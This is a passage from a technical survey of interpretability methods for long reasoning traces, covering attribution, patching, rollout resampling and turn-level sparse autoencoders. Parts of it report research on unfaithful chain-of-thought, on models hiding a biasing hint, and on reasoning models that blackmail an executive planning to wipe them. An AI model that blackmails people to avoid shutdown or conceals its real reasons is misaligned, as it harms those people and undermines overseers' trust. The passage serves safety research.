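With M target tokens, N tokens in total, L layers and vectors of width D, explaining each target separately takes on the order of LMND operations. FlashTrace takes on the order of LN(M + D), which is about 2,250 times fewer for 5,000 target tokens and a width of 4,096. If the trace makes up most of the text, M grows with N, so the number of attention weights to add up grows with the square of the length, although Pan and colleagues describe the growth as linear in context length. Adding the weights is simple, so it should take little time at a few thousand tokens.

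FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to explain a 5,000-token output, while Information Flow Routes, the single-token method it extends, took over 38 minutes. The paper's headline speed-up of 130 times comes from this comparison, which used a prompt of only 100 tokens and a machine with five 80 GB GPUs. The advantage is much smaller when the output is short. On question-answering prompts of 4,096 tokens, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and Information Flow Routes took 12.7, while AttnLRP took only 2.6.

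For a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens, recomputing each layer's attention weights when needed, instead of storing them all, cut peak memory from 35 to 13 GiB but took 42% longer.

### How accurate the rankings are

Pan and colleagues mask the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and measure the probability of the original reasoning and answer after each step. RISE is the average of these probabilities, after rescaling. A low score means the probability fell early, so the ranking found tokens that mattered. The table gives RISE scores for Qwen3-8B on competition maths (MATH) and two sets of questions that require combining facts.

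| Test | FlashTrace | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.348 | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.070 |
| HotpotQA, 1,024 tokens | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.155 | 0.028 |
| HotpotQA, 4,096 tokens | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.232 | – |

FlashTrace beats the two older methods on all four tests, though barely on MATH. The first three rows include only questions the model answered correctly. The last row also includes questions it answered incorrectly, which is closer to what a safety researcher would need.

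The extra round of tracing seems to add little. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace scored 0.127 without it, 0.128 with one extra round and 0.133 with three. A second score, which also accounts for the size of each token's share, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one round. Pan and colleagues call the gain from one round significant, but these figures don't support that. One likely reason for the small effect is that the tests discard credit given to the reasoning and rank only the prompt tokens. The reasoning can therefore receive 90% of the credit without affecting the result, as long as the remaining 10% goes to the right prompt tokens.

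Treating the answer as one target loses some accuracy. On MoreHopQA, where lower scores are better, FlashTrace scored 0.128 in 0.72 seconds, while a version that traced every reasoning token separately scored 0.116 in 11.2 seconds. Pan and colleagues also found that FlashTrace can miss evidence spread thinly over many tokens and can assign too much importance to formatting and connecting words. FlashTrace uses the attention weights from the original run, so, like the feature graphs, it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

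Another comparison is less favourable to FlashTrace. In one task, the model follows a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace found 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, while no older method found more than about 25%. When Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the body of the passage and selected up to 30% of them on the longer chains, FlashTrace found 77%, while Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP each found 79%. The older methods had probably assigned much of their attribution to tokens outside the passage, such as the question.

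Most of these tests used prompts of about 1,000 tokens, and none of the prompts in the table exceeded 4,096. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) applied attribution to reasoning generated with a limit of 16,384 tokens, but left out traces that exhausted the GPU's memory, which were probably the longest.

### Scores that add up to a measured change

DeltaTrace needs two forward passes, one with the original prompt and one with the masked prompt, followed by one backward pass. It uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the gradient at the original activations. If masking changes an activation by 2 and the next value by 3, the slope is 1.5, even if the curve between those points is uneven. This avoids the error that saturated attention causes in attribution patching.

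When two inputs change together, the method divides their joint effect equally. Suppose an attention weight is 0.2 with the masked prompt and 0.6 with the original, while the value it multiplies is 1 and then 2. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The change in the weight accounts for 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of the rise, and the change in the value accounts for 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The shares always add up to the measured change, so the token scores add up to the total drop in F. A token's score can also be negative, which means the token made the response less likely.

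On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks. Over 16 examples, it took about as long as FlashTrace (11.4 seconds compared with 12.2). Its extra memory grows only linearly with length.

Only the total is measured directly. Its division among tokens depends on the rules for sharing joint effects, so a token's score is not the change from masking that token alone. The choice of target also matters in long responses. If masking an instruction about style lowers the log-probability of 2,000 tokens by 0.01 each, the total drop is 20. If masking a key number reduces the probability of one decisive token from 99% to 1%, the log-probability drops by only 4.6. A researcher who wants to explain the decision should score that token or the sentence containing it, not the full response.

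### Moving a trace's activations into a direct answer

These methods rank words, but not the parts of the model that use them. Dura and colleagues tested attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B by copying their outputs from a run with written reasoning into a run with a direct answer. They used 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of school-level arithmetic questions.

Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect. The researchers then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group and copied the outputs of all the chosen heads at once. This moved the model's next-token probabilities substantially closer to those it had after written reasoning. Before patching, the average distance between the two sets of probabilities was 0.3865, where 0 means identical. Activations from a different problem's trace had a weaker effect, and random values did not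 reproduce the improvement. The heads' outputs therefore seem to contain both problem-specific and more general information.

The researchers also disabled the selected heads. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model then solved.

| Heads disabled | With written reasoning | With a direct answer | As a bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen by patching from the same problem | 0 | 4 | 3 |
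| Chosen by patching from another problem | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chosen by patching in random values | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The contrast between 0 and 12 is strong evidence that the selected heads matter for this task, but weaker evidence that they are specific to reasoning, because disabling them also damaged direct answers and bare arithmetic. Disabling heads chosen with random values did nearly as much harm, and the difference of four problems could be chance. The model also wrote new text while the heads were disabled, and it sometimes left out the phrase that introduces the answer or mixed in details from the example problem. The drop in accuracy therefore partly reflects damage to its writing.

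Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, also found that useful information was spread widely. They patched features from prompts with worked examples into prompts without them. This made correct answers more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The inputs had at most 256 tokens, and the patches covered only the last position.

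Both studies prompted ordinary language models to show their working. Models trained to reason write far longer traces, with false starts and corrections. Dura and colleagues also measured the patches' effect only on the first token of the answer.

### Using circuits to detect unfaithful reasoning

A trace is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, for example by justifying a choice the model had already made. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, look for such cases by comparing feature graphs with the written reasoning. They call tracing a circuit for a full trace computationally expensive, so their method, CIE-Scorer, traces a small graph for each sentence:

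1. **Discard predictable tokens**, where the model had little doubt about what to write.
2. **Test the remaining tokens.** Replace each one, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change.
3. **Trace a small graph.** Keep a fixed number of the most important tokens, start from the last of them and include only features at the selected positions.
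4. **Compare two summaries of the trace.** Build one from the sentence graphs and the other from the model's average activations over each sentence. The further apart they are, the more likely it is that the trace is unfaithful.

The second step lets the model rewrite text, so only the tracing itself uses a fixed trace.

With a fixed number of tokens per sentence, the total size of the graphs grows in proportion to the number of sentences rather than the square of the trace's length. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV, an earlier method that traces every position, and used 48% to 55% less peak memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets on an 80 GB GPU.

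CIE-Scorer classified 69% to 78% of traces correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text. These percentages measure agreement with human annotators, who labelled traces by visible signs of unfaithfulness rather than by the computation that produced them. CIE-Scorer was also trained on such labels, and it transferred poorly between the algebra problems and most of the other subjects.

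Each small graph uses only the question and a single sentence as context, and its features come only from selected tokens in that sentence, so it cannot show the model drawing on a result from 50 sentences earlier. The method links sentences by their order and similarity instead of tracing the influence between them. This may be enough to flag a suspicious trace, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

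### What the model would have written instead

A fixed-trace analysis gives the model's exact probabilities for the first token after an intervention. The probabilities for later tokens depend on the original tokens, which the model might not have written with the intervention in place.

Suppose an agent's trace includes "I'll ask the user before deleting the folder", and suppressing a feature lowers the probability of "ask" from 95% to 40%. The feature clearly supported that word. But "ask" stays in the fixed trace, so the model processes the rest of the text as though it had generated that word. Without "ask" in the trace, the model might have written "check with the user", which would lead to the same behaviour, or it might have deleted the folder.

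Small changes over many tokens are just as hard to interpret. If an intervention lowers the probability of each of 20 important tokens from 99% to 90%, the chance of writing all 20 falls from 82% to 12%. The chance of reaching the same answer might hardly change, because the model could express the same reasoning in other words, or it might fall sharply, if the model wrote one wrong number and used it in every later step.

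Deletion tests such as RISE have the same limitation, since they measure the probability of the original text. A low score shows that the ranking found prompt tokens the original text depended on, but not that the model would have answered differently without them.

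## Regenerating the trace after an intervention

To test whether changing one point in the trace would change the model's answer, a researcher makes the change, deletes everything after it and lets the model write the rest again. Models choose each token at random according to its probability, so a single new ending is weak evidence. The researcher therefore samples many endings, called rollouts, and compares how often each answer appears.

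### How models respond to a change

Suppose a trace contains "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 6 = 90" and a researcher changes the first 96 to 69. If the researcher keeps the later text fixed, the model assigns it a much lower probability, which suggests that the number is decisive. But if the model regenerates the text after 69, it may correct the error and still answer 90.

Models sometimes correct their own errors later in a trace. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of a correct answer from each token of 1,610 maths traces. In one trace by Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the chance fell from 69% to 34% at one token, and later from 44% to 16% at another. It rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. A model can also restate a deleted sentence a few lines later, or reach the same answer by another method.

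### How Thought Anchors scores a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems. They chose ten hard problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each, 20 in all. Such problems suit the method because a sentence can have little effect on the result if the model nearly always gives the same answer.

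They first tried stopping the model after each sentence and forcing an immediate answer, 100 times per sentence. By this test, calculations matter most. But a calculation may follow almost automatically from a plan the model chose much earlier, and the plan gets no credit if the model has no chance to carry it out. Their main measure therefore lets the model finish:

1. **Cut the trace just before a sentence** and sample 100 rollouts. Each starts with a replacement sentence and ends in an answer.
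2. **Cut it just after the sentence** and sample 100 more. These also serve as the "before" rollouts for the next sentence, so a trace needs only about one set per sentence.
3. **Discard replacements that mean much the same as the original.** A small language model turns both sentences into vectors, and a replacement counts as different if their cosine similarity (how closely the vectors point the same way) is below 0.8. This was the median in the dataset, so about half of the replacements survive.
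4. **Compare the answers** in the two sets.

The importance of sentence Sᵢ is

**D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]**

where Tᵢ is the replacement, ≉ means "differs in meaning from", A′ is the answer without the original sentence and A is the answer with it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Suppose 80% of rollouts answer "19" with the sentence and 40% without it, while the rest answer "20". The importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped.

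If the model kept regenerating the same sentence, we would learn little about what happens without it, so the filter keeps only replacements with a different meaning. But calculations rarely have such replacements, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

### Which sentences mattered

Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, including those where the model backtracks from an earlier step, had more effect on the answer than sentences that recall facts or carry out calculations. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the same pattern.

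One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three bits. The model's chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

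*Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes* applied the same methods to legal reasoning and found that the most influential sentences were mainly those that retrieved facts, rather than those that planned. The type of sentence that matters most probably depends on the task.

### Two measures that need no rollouts

A single pass over the finished trace is enough to measure how much attention each sentence receives from later ones. Bogdan and colleagues looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few sentences at least four sentences back. To test whether these heads matter, they disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on a set of MATH problems fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled receiver heads, and to 37% when they disabled other heads from the same layers.

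The second measure, attention suppression, is a causal test on a fixed trace. The researcher blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions change at each later sentence. This takes one pass per sentence, or about half a minute of GPU time for a 6,000-token trace of 150 sentences in the example 8-billion-parameter model.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
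| Attention received and regeneration | 0.22 |
| Attention received and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and regeneration, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Suppression and regeneration, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

The measures should not agree perfectly, because suppression is meant to measure direct effects, while regeneration includes everything that follows from a sentence. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between suppression and regeneration substantial given these differences. It is still too weak for a researcher to rely on either of the measures that take less compute to decide which sentences to leave untested.

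### The cost of rollouts

With M sentences, R rollouts per sentence and T tokens, the average rollout has to write about half the trace, so the total is

**M × R × T/2** tokens.

For a 6,000-token trace with 150 sentences and 100 rollouts per sentence, the total is 150 × 100 × 3,000 = 45 million tokens. If the average sentence length stays the same, the number of sentences M grows in proportion to the trace length T, so the total grows with T². A trace of 32,768 tokens would require generating about 1.3 billion tokens.

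At the GPU speed assumed earlier, the arithmetic for 45 million tokens would take 27 minutes. Generation takes longer because each rollout produces its tokens one at a time. If 100 rollouts run in parallel and each step takes 20 milliseconds, the GPU generates 5,000 tokens a second and finishes in two and a half hours. The table compares this with an exact sweep of the residual stream over the same trace.

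| | Regeneration | Layer-by-position sweep |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | 150 sentences | 192,000 activations |
| Tokens | 45 million written | 1.15 billion processed |
| GPU time | 2.5 hours | 11 hours, or 3 with stored values |
| What it measures | Change in the final answer | Change in the probabilities of the existing text |
| What it requires | A model that will continue a partial trace | Access to activations and an aligned comparison prompt |

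The two experiments take similar amounts of time, so compute is a poor reason to choose one over the other. Combining them takes much longer. Patching each of the 192,000 activations and sampling 100 rollouts after each patch would require generating 58 billion tokens, which would take 133 days on one GPU.

Testing every token instead of every sentence multiplies the number of rollouts by the number of tokens in a sentence, 40 in this example. Ko and colleagues ran 64 rollouts for every token, which took 4,047 GPU-hours on A100s. The average per trace was 0.6 GPU-hours for school-level problems, 3 for MATH and 7.5 for the 2025 AIME. These figures would be higher if they hadn't limited rollout length, to 4,096 tokens in the case of the AIME.

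### How many rollouts a small effect needs

If the true chance of an answer is p, an estimate from R rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R). At p = 0.5 and R = 100, that is 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 7 points. A researcher needs about 4/d² rollouts per sentence to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

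| Change in the answer rate | Rollouts per sentence | Tokens for the 6,000-token trace | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 45 million | 2.5 hours |
| 10 points | 400 | 180 million | 10 hours |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 720 million | 40 hours |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 4.5 billion | 10 days |

The filter discards half of the replacements, which raises these numbers by about 50%. The importance score is also biased upwards because it cannot be negative. With two possible answers and no real effect, the score averages about 0.01 when both sets have 100 rollouts, and 0.055 when only ten replacements remain after filtering.

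Testing many positions produces more false positives. If none of the 150 sentences had any effect, seven or eight would still appear significant at the 5% level, and the largest apparent change would be around 20 points. A researcher should therefore retest the sentences with the largest apparent effects using new rollouts. *Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026), which measures the effect of restarting a trace from every stored point, recommends stating whether a reported gain comes from the rollouts used to choose the restart point or from new ones.

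Studying only successful traces can also mislead. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves that the chance of success rises on average over the course of traces that end correctly. The selection is enough to produce this rise, so the rise is weak evidence that the individual steps are good.

Ko and colleagues guard against noise by counting a token as a "cliff" only if the chance of success drops by more than 10 points plus a margin for sampling error. With 64 rollouts, the threshold is 18 to 24 points. But some of their 709 cliffs must still be noise. The chance of success before a token is an average over every token the model might write next. If the model gave the chosen token a probability of q, then

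**drop = (1 − q) × (chance after another token − chance after this one)**

and the drop cannot exceed 1 − q. The paper classes 9% to 48% of each model's cliffs as "deterministic", which means that q was above 99%. Such a token can lower the chance of success by at most one point. By the paper's own counts, this affects about 207 of the 709 cliffs.

Many of the other cliffs are real. Ko and colleagues took incorrect traces and ran new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama 3.1 8B on school-level problems, 60% of the rollouts from before the token succeeded, compared with 23% of those from after it.

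### Spending rollouts where they matter

A researcher can use the same bound to see where to save rollouts. One forward pass over the finished trace gives q for every token, and q was above 99% for 64% to 78% of the tokens in Ko and colleagues' traces. A researcher studying a trace token by token can skip nearly all of these, testing one occasionally in case many small changes add up.

Choosing the positions where the model is most uncertain about the next token is less reliable. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model can be uncertain between "company" and "company's" even when the choice doesn't affect the answer.

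Neighbouring positions can also share rollouts. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 1.77 billion tokens from two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rollouts, as theory predicts. With enough rollouts, the answer rates were nearly flat over long stretches and changed suddenly at a few forking points. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) had already used statistical tests to find such changes.

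The newer method locates the forks and averages the rollouts between them. When it tested every fourth token, 30 rollouts per position gave estimates as accurate as about 100 without averaging. Testing fewer positions and averaging cut the total compute to an eighth with only a small increase in error. At the largest forks, however, averaging gave slightly worse estimates than the raw data. The rollouts had at most 1,536 tokens, so the savings on long traces are unknown.

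If long traces have no more forks than short ones, the number of stretches to measure stays fixed and the compute required could grow in proportion to T instead of T². If longer traces have more forks, averaging only lowers the constant factor.

Bigelow and colleagues still spread their rollouts evenly and leave an adaptive choice of positions to future work. Microsoft's earlier *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an adaptive search that measures the chance of success at both ends of a segment and splits the segment if the two differ enough. If one token among 6,000 is decisive, the search would find it in about 13 splits, using roughly 4 million tokens at 100 rollouts per split. It can miss a fall and recovery in the chance of success within a single segment, such as the one in the Qwen3-4B trace above.

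*TRACE*, a 2026 method for allocating rollouts when training agents, uses a learned predictor to send rollouts to starting points from which some attempts will probably succeed and others fail. This helps training, but the chance of success can stay at 50% through twenty sentences, none of which matters. For interpretability research, the best places to sample are those where the chance seems to change.

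### When a deleted idea returns

The filter in *Thought Anchors* checks only the first replacement sentence, so the deleted idea can return later in the rollout. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut and regenerate the trace wherever the idea reappears, until it no longer does. They call the number of repeats the deleted sentence's resilience. They then recompute that sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

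They applied this to a test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four repeats and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points if there were two outcomes at even odds. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. The original measure had given all types of sentence similar scores.

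The result for plans partly follows from the setup, because a trace in which no blackmail plan appears is unlikely to end in blackmail. The result for survival is more informative, though Macar and colleagues don't treat it as proof that self-preservation played no part. A model could represent that goal internally without writing it down.

The same researchers also compared inserting handwritten sentences with inserting sentences the model itself had produced at that point. Handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The models' own sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The models continued as if nothing had changed after 25% of the handwritten insertions, but after only 11% of the insertions of their own sentences. Experiments with handwritten edits may therefore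 underestimate how much the reasoning matters, but getting suitable sentences from the model takes extra sampling.

To study the effect of a type of sentence, researchers can spread rollouts across many traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, sampled a single rollout from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely. This design shows which types of sentence usually influence the model's decision, but it can't identify which sentence determined the outcome of a particular trace.

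### What rollouts reveal about mechanism

A common objection is that rollouts treat the model as a black box. They can show that a sentence changed the answer, but not which heads or features used that sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* adds that resampling takes a lot of compute and is less local than its own method, because resampling also changes all the later text.

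In a conference talk in March 2026, Macar and colleagues compared a model's written reasoning to the activations in a forward pass. Bogdan and colleagues similarly describe sentences as the intermediate states of the computation. On this view, replacing a sentence already intervenes on the mechanism, at a coarser scale. This reply is convincing when the model has to write a result down to use it, as with the decimal conversion.

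It is weaker when the cause never appears in the text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then moved the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The experiment shows that the hint biased many small steps, but not how the model carried the hint from one step to the next.

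To answer that, a researcher has to look at activations. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues used activations to predict and control a model's uncertainty during its reasoning, which suggests that the alternatives seen in rollouts have some counterpart inside the model.

Researchers can also use rollouts to choose where to patch. In the base-16 problem, rollouts single out sentence 13, and researchers could then use patching to study why the model proposed a decimal conversion there. If about 500 tokens come before the sentence, a full residual-stream sweep of the 8-billion-parameter model takes around four minutes. For a decisive sentence near the end of a 6,000-token trace, the sweep would take most of the original 11 hours.

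## Testing sentences, spans and turns instead of tokens

A researcher can skip most of the tests in a sweep by patching positions in blocks and splitting only the blocks that have an effect, much as Kramár and colleagues did with random blocks of nodes. When only a few positions matter, this cuts thousands of passes to dozens. But the method fails when a block's effect doesn't predict the effects of the positions in it, which is common.

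### Searching by halves

A researcher with a text of 16,384 tokens and a comparison prompt aligned with it might want to know at which positions the residual stream matters at one chosen layer.

1. Patch the first 8,192 positions together and note the change in the output.
2. Do the same for the other 8,192.
3. Split any half that had an effect into two blocks of 4,096, and test each.
4. Keep splitting until the blocks are single positions.

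Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, there are 14 levels. If only one position matters, the search needs two tests per level, or 28 in all, instead of 16,384. For the 8-billion-parameter model at the speed assumed earlier, the search takes 19 seconds instead of three hours. Doubling the text adds only two tests, although each test takes longer.

The saving shrinks as more positions matter. The table gives the worst case, in which the important positions are spread evenly through the text.

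| Important positions | Tests | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 seconds |
| 16 | 350 | 4 minutes |
| 128 | 2,046 | 23 minutes |
| 1,024 | 10,238 | 1.9 hours |
| 2,048 | 16,382 | 3 hours |

Once one position in eight matters, the search takes as long as testing every position. It is faster when the important positions are next to each other, and needs only 50 tests to find sixteen in a row if they fill one block. Important tokens probably tend to sit together, because a fact or an instruction takes up a phrase.

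The blocks can also match the text's own divisions, such as sentences. At 40 tokens per sentence, 16,384 tokens make about 410 sentences, and testing every one at a single layer takes under five minutes. Several methods already work with units larger than a token. *Thought Anchors* resamples sentences, Haklay and colleagues pool scores over named spans, and Pan and colleagues treat a whole answer as one target.

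Ending blocks at sentence boundaries keeps names and numbers whole, but researchers then can't locate an effect more precisely than the sentence. If patching "Do not delete the backup folder" changes what an agent does, the researcher can't tell whether the agent relied on "not" or on "backup". Patching the whole sentence also hides how information moves between its tokens.

### When a group's effect misleads

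Suppose one sentence raises the logit difference by 5 and its neighbour lowers it by 5. Patching both leaves the output unchanged, so a search that tests them together discards both.

Repeated information, which also makes single patches miss effects, causes a different failure in the search. If either of two copies is enough for the answer, the search detects their effect while both are in the same block but misses it once a split separates them.

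For two units A and B, the arithmetic is

**effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B + interaction.**

The interaction is zero in the first example, where the two effects cancel, and is the entire effect in the second. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger group has one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. Ten sentences have 1,013 of these terms, so measuring them all is infeasible for a long text.

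Real interactions can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched groups of attention heads at all positions in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts. The comparison prompt in each pair used new names and repeated none of them. The published circuit for this task contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
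| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less than patching the circuit alone did, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. If the heads' effects were additive, the drop would have been 6.19. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit works, but push towards the wrong name once it is patched.

Single components show the same dependence. Patching one backup head lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 after the three heads that normally copy the name were removed. On the greater-than task, disabling one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.37 and disabling another lowered it by 0.52, but disabling both lowered it by 1.11, which is more than the sum. When components work in sequence, their joint effect is instead smaller than the sum, because disabling the first stage already removes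 part of the second stage's effect.

Interactions also explain why tests of necessity and sufficiency disagree. Putting one name-copying head's original output into the comparison run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing that output from the original run lowered it by only 0.29. The gap between these two effects equals the head's interaction with the rest of the model.

The maximum size of this gap depends on how much changing the prompt shifts the component, how much it shifts everything else, and how curved the function from that point in the model to the output is. When the two prompts only swapped the names, necessity and sufficiency scores ranked GPT-2 Small's heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. With new names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

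This is a bad sign for large blocks, since replacing a whole turn changes many activations by a large amount. However, the experiments grouped heads rather than positions and used single sentences. The same algebra applies to positions, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly distant parts of a long transcript interact.

A search by halves provides a partial check for interactions without extra measurements. It has already measured each block and both of its halves, so the researcher can compare the block's effect with the sum of the halves' effects. A large gap means that the halves interact and that a half with no effect of its own may still matter. The check misses effects that cancel inside a block the search never split. Repeating the search with positions assigned to two groups at random would separate a cancelling pair about half the time.

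### Averaging features over a turn

Larger units can also reduce the number of active features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train a sparse autoencoder on the average of the residual stream over a turn, where a turn is one message from the user or the model:

**x̄ = (1/n) Σₜ xₜ**

Here n is the number of tokens in the turn and xₜ is the residual stream at token t. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct x̄ from about 128 active features. A 500-token turn therefore has about 128 feature activations to read, compared with about 64,000 from a per-token autoencoder of the same sparsity.

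The average has the same shape as a single activation, so the training code needs no changes. Der and colleagues trained on about 1.6 million turns from public chatbot conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which took an hour and a half on four H100s. Averaging weakens whatever varies from one token to the next and keeps what persists, such as topic and tone.

In one example, the model states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The per-token features related to digits and numerical reasoning. A turn-averaged feature related to incorrect answers to puzzles about excluded digits, which is much closer to what an auditor wants to know.

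Two tests on 2,000 turns compared turn-averaged features with per-token features ranked by their strongest activation in the turn. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features. In the second, it judged which list described a turn more completely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that it preferred the turn-averaged list 77% of the time, and the full paper gives 80%.

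That preference varied across four judging set-ups, from 51%, which is chance, to 84%. The 51% came from Sonnet when the researchers started its reply for it, which they consider an unreliable way to use that model. Turn-averaged features also scored slightly higher on a measure that used no judge, with an average similarity to the turn's summary of 0.663, compared with 0.617 for the per-token list.

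The features also worked on whole documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, which Der and colleagues treated as single turns. These were about 150 times the average length in training. For a computer graphics paper of 30,023 tokens, computer graphics appeared in the turn-averaged list but not in the per-token list. Der and colleagues chose the two published examples from about 50 documents, so the examples show that the method can work at this length but not how often it does.

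For attribution, they used conversations instead of these long documents. Each node in their graphs is one feature on one turn at one of four layers. A 20,000-token conversation with 40 turns would have about 20,500 nodes and a 1.7 GB matrix. If each node were a feature on one token instead of one turn, the same conversation would have 10 million nodes and a 420 TB matrix. Each backward pass still covers the whole text, so a full graph would take about five GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter example model.

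One experiment used a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. Eight questions each targeted one paragraph. The targeted paragraph always received a larger share of the attribution than it did with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the share for the paragraph about showing mathematical working rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Both figures are below the 8.3% that each paragraph would get from an equal split, so that paragraph stood out in the graph only by comparison with the neutral question.

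Per-token features did about as well on this test when the researchers pooled them over each paragraph. The two approaches gave different results on a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The turn-averaged graph linked the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The pooled per-token graph linked it to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". This is one conversation, and the researchers picked out the chain by hand.

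They also checked the edges by strengthening a feature throughout one turn and measuring the change in its target. Across 300 conversations of two to six turns, the target almost always changed in the predicted direction. The predicted sizes of the changes were less accurate for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones. They were also less accurate in longer conversations, which is a problem for a method meant for long texts.

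Averaging over the tokens in a turn can obscure brief details and loses the order of events. One wrong file name in a 500-token turn contributes a five-hundredth of the average. Der and colleagues note that models may also store a summary of a sentence at its full stop, and an equal average gives that position no extra weight. The team tried a nested autoencoder that learns features for turns and tokens together. Its graphs left the least unexplained, but its feature lists did worse than the others when judged for completeness.

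### Training a model to use fewer connections

Larger units leave the model as it is. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model so that there are fewer connections to trace. They add a gate to every pair of positions in every attention head. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the query and the key, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Further training then solves

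**minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ**

where τ is a limit close to the original model's loss. When the model does better than the limit, training pushes harder to close gates. When it does worse, the pressure eases.

This took 14 days on one H100 for the open model OLMo-7B. The model's loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and 0.44% of its attention links stayed active, compared with 0.22% in GPT-2 Small.

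Draye and colleagues found that the circuits accounting for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer now had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links, depending on the task. GPT-2's circuit for copying a string of letters had 9 heads instead of 61. Finding which heads carried the edges of a feature graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed links carry nothing and don't need testing.

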